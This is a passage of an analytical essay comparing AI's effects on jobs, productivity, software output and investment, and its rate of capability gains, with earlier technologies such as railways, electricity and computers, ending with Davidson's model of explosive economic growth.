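In 1880 more than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and by 1970 only about 3% were. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, compare that shift with later ones by measuring occupational churn, or how much the shares of workers in different occupations change over a period. They sort workers into about 20 broad groups and find each group's share of all jobs at the start and end of a decade. Then they add up the changes, counting losses and gains alike:

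churn = |change in group 1's share| + |change in group 2's share| + …

Suppose that 40 of every 100 workers farm, 35 work in factories and 25 work in offices. Ten years later, 36 farm, 35 work in factories and 29 in offices. Churn is the sum of the changes in each group's share, whether up or down, so here it is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 percentage points. In the real data, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment between 2012 and 2022, which added 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.4.

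Farming's decline was close to the invented example. Its share of employment fell by about 4 points a decade for ninety years. Other groups had to gain whatever farming lost, so its decline alone produced about 8 points of churn in a typical decade. The most volatile period was 1940–1970, when farming lost more than 13 points and transport jobs fell from 15% to 8% of employment as Americans switched from railways to cars. Churn probably understates the disruption of those years, because many people who left farming also had to move to a city.

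The mix of occupations changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any earlier period that Deming and colleagues measured. Yet the internet spread during those years, and researchers warned in a widely cited study that computers might soon replace nearly half of all jobs.

The period of low churn seems to have ended after 2019. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but churn from 2010 to 2022 was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly higher again from 2010 to 2024. Some of this increase comes from comparing periods of different lengths. If every group's share kept changing at the same speed, twelve years would produce a third more churn than nine, and fourteen years over half more. The 2024 figure also comes from a different survey. But some individual changes were large. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in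 2023, and jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.

Chatbots can't have caused most of this, since OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022. Deming and colleagues suspect that an older kind of AI, the software online shops use to predict what customers will buy, helped reduce the number of shop jobs. They leave open whether the other changes were lasting or a temporary result of the pandemic.

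### ChatGPT's early years beside those of the internet

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of jobs with a dissimilarity index. This kind of index is usually half the sum that Deming and colleagues use, so it gives the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the earlier mix. In the invented example, that share would be 4%.

The Budget Lab compared the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* (October 2025), the lab's researchers report that the mix of jobs had changed "marginally faster" than in the earlier periods. They doubt that AI was the main cause, because the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch. The share of workers in the jobs where AI could save the most time had also stayed steady. An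 update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The early internet years fall within the calmest period in Deming and colleagues' record, so a change slightly faster than the one in those years could still be much slower than the changes of 1940–1970. The Yale result therefore doesn't support the claim that AI has already changed the job market at an unprecedented rate, and is some evidence against it.

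### How large a change could the index miss?

The Budget Lab's researchers say their method would detect widespread disruption but might miss a small effect that is just beginning. Several studies have looked for such an effect among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, after accounting for how each firm was doing. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

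A loss of that size would barely affect the Yale index. If young people in exposed occupations made up 2% of all workers and 16% of them moved to other occupations, the index would rise by about 0.3 points. If firms filled the same jobs with older people, it would not rise at all. The index also misses anyone who never finds a first job, because it covers only people who have work.

The evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13% less, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when counting people who wanted a job but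 were not looking for one. Both results could be right, because a graduate who settles for a worse job is not unemployed, and losses in a few subjects might not show up in an average over all graduates.

There may be a larger gap among office workers of all ages. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In an economy with about 160 million jobs, that lowers the white-collar share by roughly one percentage point, which would add about one point to a dissimilarity index. The researchers who made the estimate warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

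Even if an alarming forecast came true, its early effects could be small. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Suppose those jobs make up 5% of employment. If half of them disappeared at an even pace and the workers moved to other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.75 points in the first eighteen months. Few people would notice a change that small while the mix of jobs was already shifting for other reasons.

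The Yale result is strong evidence that AI has not already displaced, say, a tenth of the workforce, because that would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about AI's eventual effect. Someone who expects AI to match electricity, after a similarly long delay, might have put the chance of flat employment data by now at 90%, and someone who expects little from AI might have put it at 95%. These estimates are so close that seeing flat data should hardly change either person's mind.

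### Is each hour of work producing more?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year in American businesses outside farming between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 1947 | 2.2 | 32 years |
| 1995–2004 | about 3 | 23 years |
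| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 47 years |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 30 years |

The 1995–2004 figure is the usual estimate for the surge that economists credit largely to computers. Recent growth is well above the rate in the slow years after 2007. But it is almost exactly the post-war average and clearly below the computer surge, so by this measure nothing unprecedented has happened yet.

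Choosing a later starting date makes recent productivity growth look faster. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculates that productivity grew 2.7% a year from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That period begins just after ChatGPT's launch, but Batten chose it because productivity growth started to pick up then, which biases the average upwards. The period is also less than a third as long as the surge of 1995–2004.

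Single quarters are even less reliable. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics had first estimated at 3.6%. Productivity grew by only 2.4% over the whole year, so the other three quarters averaged about 1.6%. Growth was also fast a year earlier, at a rate the bureau put at 5.2% in March 2026. The bureau has since described the 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020, so it must have lowered the 2025 figure.

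The March revision also raised growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. An effect of 0.2 points a year could therefore appear or vanish when the bureau updates its data. By a rough estimate, AI's effect could be larger than that. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most studies found that AI raised productivity by 15–50% on particular tasks. If those gains applied to the 6.3% of working hours in which Americans were using generative AI by mid-2026, and carried through fully to output, total output would be 0.9% to 3.2% higher. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch, that is 0.3 to 0.9 points a year.

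The top of this range would be a large effect, though smaller than the 1.5 percentage points a year that economists attribute to information technology in 1995–2004. The bottom would be hard to distinguish from data revisions and ordinary economic fluctuations. The official figures are therefore consistent with either no effect from AI or a useful, growing one, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI has already doubled what most people can do in an hour.

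In the same release, workers' pay and benefits made up 52.7% of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share had been drifting downwards since about 2000, long before generative AI, so a new low was not very surprising, although people who expect machines to replace workers would also predict a fall like this.

### More code, but not many more programs

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their output should show its effects earlier than national figures do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025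 and 44.3 in April 2026.

AI was probably responsible for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods compared AI users only with people who had not yet started using it. These gave increases of about 14% and 18%, which could have been due to chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

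The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not just split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that the company later had to undo stayed flat. But the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, much as electric motors had helped new factories more than old ones.

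Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, from writing code to releasing finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

| What developers produced | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
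| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this by the later stages, in which people still have to check the code, test it and decide what to release. They describe production with the CES formula that Hanson used for growth modes, and estimate that AI's output and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, their estimate implies

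output = ((*x*^−3 + *y*^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

where *x* is the amount of code, *y* is the human effort spent on it afterwards, and both start at 1. If code increases 2.8-fold and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. If code becomes unlimited, output still rises by only 26%. More code is almost worthless at that point, while more human effort, or an AI that could replace it, would be worth a great deal.

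The 30% increase in releases may understate the effect of the newest tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that this figure leaves out any effect of the most independent coding agents, which could not release software by themselves. It also leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. But 30% may still overstate the benefit to users. New apps have become more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store, though total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Many of the extra apps have almost no users, either because they are poor or because people have not found them yet.

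If programmers produced 2% of a country's output and AI raised their output by 30%, total output would get a one-time increase of about 0.6%. That would be an impressive gain for one occupation but hardly noticeable in national statistics. AI would have to bring similar gains to many other occupations before productivity growth looked unusual.

### Spending compared with the railways and telecoms

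Companies are investing in AI on a historic scale, though not a record one. Investment booms are usually compared by their share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky estimates that American railway investment was 6% of GDP in the late nineteenth century (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). For 2026, the best available figure for AI investment in the United States is 1.8% of GDP, an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs reported by AskFuzz. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) compares spending by the largest cloud-computing companies with booms after the railways.

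| Investment | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, late nineteenth century | 6% | Advisor Perspectives |
| Telecoms, 2000 | 1.2% | Slok |
| All software and information equipment, 2000 | nearly 4.5% | Deming and colleagues |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% | Slok |
| Largest cloud companies, 2025 | 1.4% | Slok |
| AI, 2026 | 1.8% | AskFuzz |
| Largest cloud companies, forecast for 2027–2029 | about 3% | Slok |

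AI investment has already passed investment in the telecoms boom but is less than a third of that in the railway boom. The telecoms figure covers only part of the technology spending of the 1990s. Spending on the broader category of software and information equipment peaked at two and a half times AI's present share, although that category includes ordinary office computers and programs that no one would count as part of a boom.

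These estimates are rough. The cloud companies build data centres around the world, so comparing their total spending with American GDP overstates its share of the American economy. They also buy equipment for purposes other than AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* notes that official data on computers also include other business computing, so growth there could inflate the estimate for AI, while cuts could hide some of AI's growth. These problems are unlikely to close the gap with the railways, but they make the exact ratio to the telecoms boom uncertain.

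Investment shows what companies expect AI to do, and they may be wrong. Telecoms companies expected enormous demand in 2000, and Slok notes that the collapse of their spending helped cause a recession. Building data centres also adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. If AI investment rose from 1.8% of GDP to 2.5% in 2027, as Goldman Sachs projects, the extra spending could add up to about 0.7 percentage points to that year's growth, less whatever was spent on imported equipment.

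Spending as a share of GDP can also fail to show rapid change, because it doesn't measure how much companies get for their money. Railway builders got roughly the same length of track for their money from one year to the next, but chips improve so quickly that the same budget buys more computing every year. AI companies could therefore spend a constant share of GDP while their computing power kept growing.

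## Is AI itself improving faster than earlier technologies did?

Output and employment measure what people have done with AI so far. AI systems could be improving extremely fast without changing either figure much, just as electric motors improved for decades before factories made good use of them. Whether AI is improving unusually fast depends on how fast other technologies improved and how often one of them improved suddenly.

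### Leaps measured in years

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search by AI Impacts researchers for sudden leaps. For measures such as the height of the tallest structure, they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record was. A record set in 1900 that the old trend would have reached in 1950 was a leap of 50 years. They called a leap large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

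Explosives provide the most extreme example. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On the old exponential trend, getting there from 2 would have taken

log₂(4,500 / 2) × 500 ≈ 11.1 × 500 ≈ 5,600 years

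If we extend the old trend as a straight line instead, the leap comes to about three million years. AI Impacts chose whichever of the two curves the earlier data more closely resembled, but the size of a leap depends a lot on that choice.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends, 15 of which had at least one large leap. Only ten events caused large, robust leaps, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first intercontinental missile. Grace estimates that trends had about one such leap per thousand years of data. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers mostly looked where they expected to find leaps. They found no substantial leaps in the two AI trends they studied, chess and image recognition. Progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stood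 out.

### How fast do technologies normally improve?

Most technologies improve without leaps of this kind. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. In a simplified form, their model is

ln(next year's cost) = ln(this year's cost) − μ + random shock

where μ is a steady rate of improvement that differs between technologies. Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used earlier data on 62 technologies to predict later costs with six different formulas. The best assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. A steady fall over time did almost as well, since production itself tends to grow exponentially.

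The table compares some of these rates with AI's. The figures for solar panels and transistors are approximate. The AI rows use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The faster AI figure comes from the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

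| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power of chemical explosives, by weight | 0.14% | 500 years |
| Solar panels per dollar, since 1980 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| Transistors per dollar | 65% | 1.4 years |
| Brightest artificial light, for 65 years from the 1940s | 90% | 13 months |
| AI time horizon, METR's first estimate | 230% | 7 months |
| AI time horizon, recent models | about 900% | less than 4 months |

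AI is the fastest in the table by a wide margin, though its record covers only a few years and the record for light covers 65. The comparison also depends on the units. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake at a constant rate of *h* per hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* hours is then e^(−*ht*), which falls to one-half when

*t* = 0.693 / *h*

If *h* falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the time horizon rises tenfold, from about 7 hours to 69, but the model's success rate on one-hour tasks rises only from 90% to 99%. The longer horizon matters to someone who wants to leave a machine alone for a week, but someone who checks its work every hour will hardly notice the change. So the table shows that AI has improved very fast at working unsupervised, but not that it became ten times as good in a year.

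### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Progress in mathematics can be measured in a more natural unit, the number of problems solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The recent solutions came from AI systems or from people relying heavily on them. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

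This would be at least a moderate leap on AI Impacts' scale. Mathematicians had been resolving fewer than one of these problems a year on average, so half a year of progress equaled more than 34 years at the earlier rate. No plausible extrapolation of that trend would have predicted this.

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. Anyone can repeat such a count, but it probably favours old questions with well-known names over more important ones that few people work on. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses a different method, in which language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. The surge appears there too. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that a single release by OpenAI in October included results on 90 of those 500 problems. The size of the surge therefore depends on the ranking, but its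 existence doesn't seem to.

A count of solved problems leaves out the failures. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still cheap for a problem that specialists had failed to solve, but the estimate excludes the cost of building the model, and the most famous result in the release probably took far more computing.

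The count also treats every problem as separate and equal, though one new idea may resolve several related problems and a resolved problem may lead nowhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas in them. The number of theorems may grow faster than their effects, as the number of books did after Gutenberg.

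The recorded date of a solution can also be misleading. A website tracks the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the site changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without anyone noticing. This is less likely to happen with the most-discussed problems.

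Finally, a fixed list of problems runs out. At most 68 of the 100 problems on djbinder's list can still be open, since mathematicians had already resolved some before the surge, and at the recent pace the open ones would run out in 13 months or less. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by sea, because anyone can invent endless new problems but most would teach us nothing. If the count falls in 2027, we won't be able to tell from the count alone whether AI has stopped improving or has run out of problems on the list that it can solve.

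### Why a steady trend can produce a sudden record

The surge may have happened in the same way as one of the leaps in AI Impacts' study. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record all at once.

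An open problem has a similar threshold, because a proof with one missing step doesn't count. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in mid-2025. If their ability kept rising steadily after that, the number of open problems they solved could have stayed near zero for months and then risen sharply. djbinder's count is therefore strong evidence that AI passed an important threshold in 2026, but weaker evidence that its underlying ability suddenly began improving faster.

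### Did the pace itself increase?

The better evidence on pace comes from indexes that combine many tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability in April and found that progress had sped up on three. The change came with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These improved about two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three mostly cover mathematics and programming. Models are easier to train in those subjects because computers can check the answers automatically.

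AI progress may have accelerated again since then, at least at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

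Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate covers well-specified tasks and that its meaning for messier work is unclear. The estimate also depends partly on models the public has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be explained by Anthropic making one large step forward and otherwise keeping to its old pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

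By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

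Both companies could be right about themselves. But if Anthropic had been moving much faster than Google for a year, we would expect Google's models to have fallen behind, and they hadn't. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in October and closer to the leading models than Google had been since February. Unless Anthropic was keeping its largest gains unreleased, the figure of 1.4 for all developers is probably a better guide to the whole field than 1.9.

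Even the higher figure is not an unusual change of pace. Grace found at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends. Artificial light went from improving by about 0.5% a year to 90% a year, far more than a doubling. Acceleration is also normal for information technology. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy and colleagues (2011) examined six measures of storing, sending and processing information, five of them going back to the nineteenth century, and found that all six had grown faster than exponentially.

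Making two years of progress in one year puts Anthropic one year ahead of its old trend, and AI Impacts' method counts only leaps of ten years or more. That threshold seems a little unfair to AI, since a year of progress is a much bigger gain when progress is fast. With a time horizon that doubles every seven months, a ten-year leap would mean a sudden increase of about 140,000 times. A technology that improves this quickly could change the world without ever making a leap that large.

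### A test that starts near zero

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small interactive puzzles whose rules are not explained. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. This increase in scores does not necessarily mean that reasoning improved seventyfold in eight months.

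A percentage score exaggerates speed in the middle of its range and hides it at both ends. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply success depends on the gap between them. Suppose that every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3 is equally hard, that the best model started at exactly 1%, and that ability then rose by the same amount each month. To reach 70.3% after eight months, the scores would have had to go like this:

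| Months after launch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1% | 4% | 13% | 38% | 70% | 90% | 97% |

The model gains 12 points in the first four months, 57 in the next four and 27 in the four after that, although its ability improves at a constant rate. Viewed alone, the middle months would look like an explosion and the last few like a stall. The real scores may not have followed this path, but the rise from 1% to 70% doesn't favor an explosion over steady progress.

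Designers want tests that current models fail, so scores on a successful new test nearly always start close to zero and can only go up. Harder versions keep a test useful for a while. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs, but only at its base difficulty. Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR needs tasks long enough to measure them. According to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR was having trouble finding such tasks by early 2026, which left a very wide range of uncertainty around its result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

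### Can any trend be made to look sudden?

A sceptic could say that all this proves very little, because almost any change looks smooth by one marker and sudden by another, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT by weight, but AI Impacts did not find that they were clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that the bomb's sudden appearance hides the work of scaling up uranium and plutonium production, which was also part of the progress. The first transatlantic telegraph beat ships by days for a short message, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

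The choice of baseline can matter even more. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a straight-line or exponential trend. But warships had been growing along an accelerating curve, much like the one von Foerster fitted to population, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but on many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

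AI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend in time horizons at a 50% success rate, though well within the margin of error, and roughly on trend at an 80% success rate. Someone could have argued for or against an acceleration by choosing which threshold to report.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a marker that someone picked after seeing the results, but it doesn't make all markers equally good. Grace found an average of 4.6 leaps per trend in features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in everything else. People can push a single feature to an extreme by sacrificing the rest, as Brunel did with the size of a ship that never filled its holds. That is much harder to do with the cost of carrying a ton of cargo. For AI, the equivalent would be the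 total cost of completing a task to a fixed standard, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking. Someone could defend that choice before seeing any data, because it is close to what users want.

Comparing durations is also safer than comparing slopes, because rescaling a chart changes how steep a line looks but not the dates on which a system first passed two fixed levels. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero to 70% in eight months, however we draw the chart. To call that unusually fast, we would need to know how long other technologies took to make a comparable improvement, and nobody has a good way to decide what counts as comparable.

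The baseline can be chosen in advance too. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity, to the early part of each series and compared their predictions with the later data. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over six months. It also checked whether counting model releases differently changed the results, because more frequent releases can make a company's progress look faster. The researchers still had to choose which tests to include, but their procedure could have found no acceleration, and it found none in one of the four markers.

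## Does AI differ in kind from every earlier technology?

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the rest. A combine harvester replaces dozens of farm workers, but people still decide what to plant, repair the machine and design the next one. Electric motors and computers changed far more jobs than the harvester did, but they too needed people to run and improve them. If AI came to do most human work, including research, it would depend on people much less than these machines did, and the history of those machines might be a poor guide to its effects.

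The most developed version of this argument is about economic growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. At that rate, which is about ten times the recent one, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. No large economy has come close. Even China, which could copy technology from richer countries, averaged 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018.

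### Why growth stopped speeding up

Davidson starts from the feedback Kremer described, in which more output fed more people, who had more ideas. He calls an input accumulable if extra output leads to more of it. For most of history, labour, machinery and technology were all accumulable, so each rise in output made the next one easier and growth sped up.

Kremer had some evidence for this besides the population estimates. He compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. There are 120 ways to order five regions, so the match is unlikely to be luck, but it could have another cause. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals for farming than Australia, which may have been enough to put it ahead.

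From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. This broke the loop, because more output now led to richer people instead of more people. Davidson thinks this explains why American output per person has since grown fairly steadily, at about 2% a year, instead of accelerating as it would have under the earlier pattern.

Another possible explanation is that useful ideas became harder to find. Davidson considers this less likely because, in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating anyway if population had kept rising with output. But those models resemble the ones his argument relies on, so they add little independent support. He also regards stagnation as highly plausible, so he doesn't treat 2% growth as a safe default. If ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers grows more slowly as populations level off, growth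 should slow down.

### Workers that output can buy

Davidson then imagines that a company announces AI robots able to do anything a human worker can do, at a lower cost. Firms could spend their output on more workers, just as they now spend it on more machines, so labour would be accumulable again. He describes this with the equation that economists use for ordinary machinery:

yearly change in *R* = *s* · *Y* − δ · *R*

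Here *R* is the stock of machines, *Y* is output, *s* is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

In today's economy this process weakens as it goes on. A standard production formula is

*Y* = *A* · *K*^α · *L*^(1−α)

where *A* is technology, *K* is machinery and *L* is labour. If α is 0.4, doubling the machinery without adding workers raises output by only 32%. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which eventually makes no difference because there is nobody left to use them. But if firms can buy *L* as well as *K*, doubling both doubles output. Output is then proportional to the combined stock of machines and AI workers, so we can write *Y* = *b* · *R*, where *b* is the yearly output from each dollar of that stock. Dividing the first equation by *R* gives

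growth rate = *s* · *b* − δ

Suppose people invest 25% of output and 5% of the stock wears out each year.

| Yearly output per dollar of machines and AI workers | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| $0.67 | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| $1.40 | 30% | 2.6 years |

So replacing every worker would not by itself produce 30% growth. The machines would also have to become about four times as productive for their cost as in the first row. If 20% of the stock wore out each year, which may be more realistic for computer chips, the machines would have to produce $2.00 per dollar. Davidson expects growth to accelerate because AI workers could also do research, which would keep raising *b*. In this simple model, harder research problems slow the acceleration but don't stop it as long as the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

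Growth of 30% a year would be far above anything on record. Davidson answers this objection by arguing that earlier record growth rates were also far above anything before them. In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first two dates depend on very rough population figures, but Davidson's argument holds even if only the last increase is real.

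Economists who had thought about long-run growth were much more sceptical. In the survey Davidson used, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the survey gave them no information about advanced AI or growth before 1900, and they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average.

Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than one-third. Together these imply at least a 10% chance of explosive growth from AI. He wrote this before ChatGPT existed, so the first estimate is probably out of date. The second depends more on economics than on progress in AI and is harder to update.

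He also asked himself whether he was claiming that "this time is different", and answered yes, in that AI research would have to pay off far more than other research has over the past century. But he also thought that AI would restore an old pattern, in which the workforce grew along with output. On this view, AI would differ from electricity and computers, but an economy with AI would resemble older economies, whose growth did accelerate.

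### One slow task can hold back the rest

In a 2019 publication, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as automation that proceeds task by task. In their model, growth can explode if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and ideas, but a few tasks that machines can't do may limit growth. Davidson adds that in this model, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so machines have to keep taking over new tasks for faster growth to last.

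Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They use the CES formula that Hanson applied to growth modes, with tasks in place of modes. Leaving out the weights for more and less important tasks, it is

*Y* = (*Y*₁^*a* + *Y*₂^*a* + *Y*₃^*a* + …)^(1/*a*)

where *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the outputs of the separate tasks and *a* is negative, so the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

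Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks with one worker each, and *a* is −1. Machines then take over some of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them for free.

| Tasks that machines do | Total output if displaced workers stay idle | Total output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
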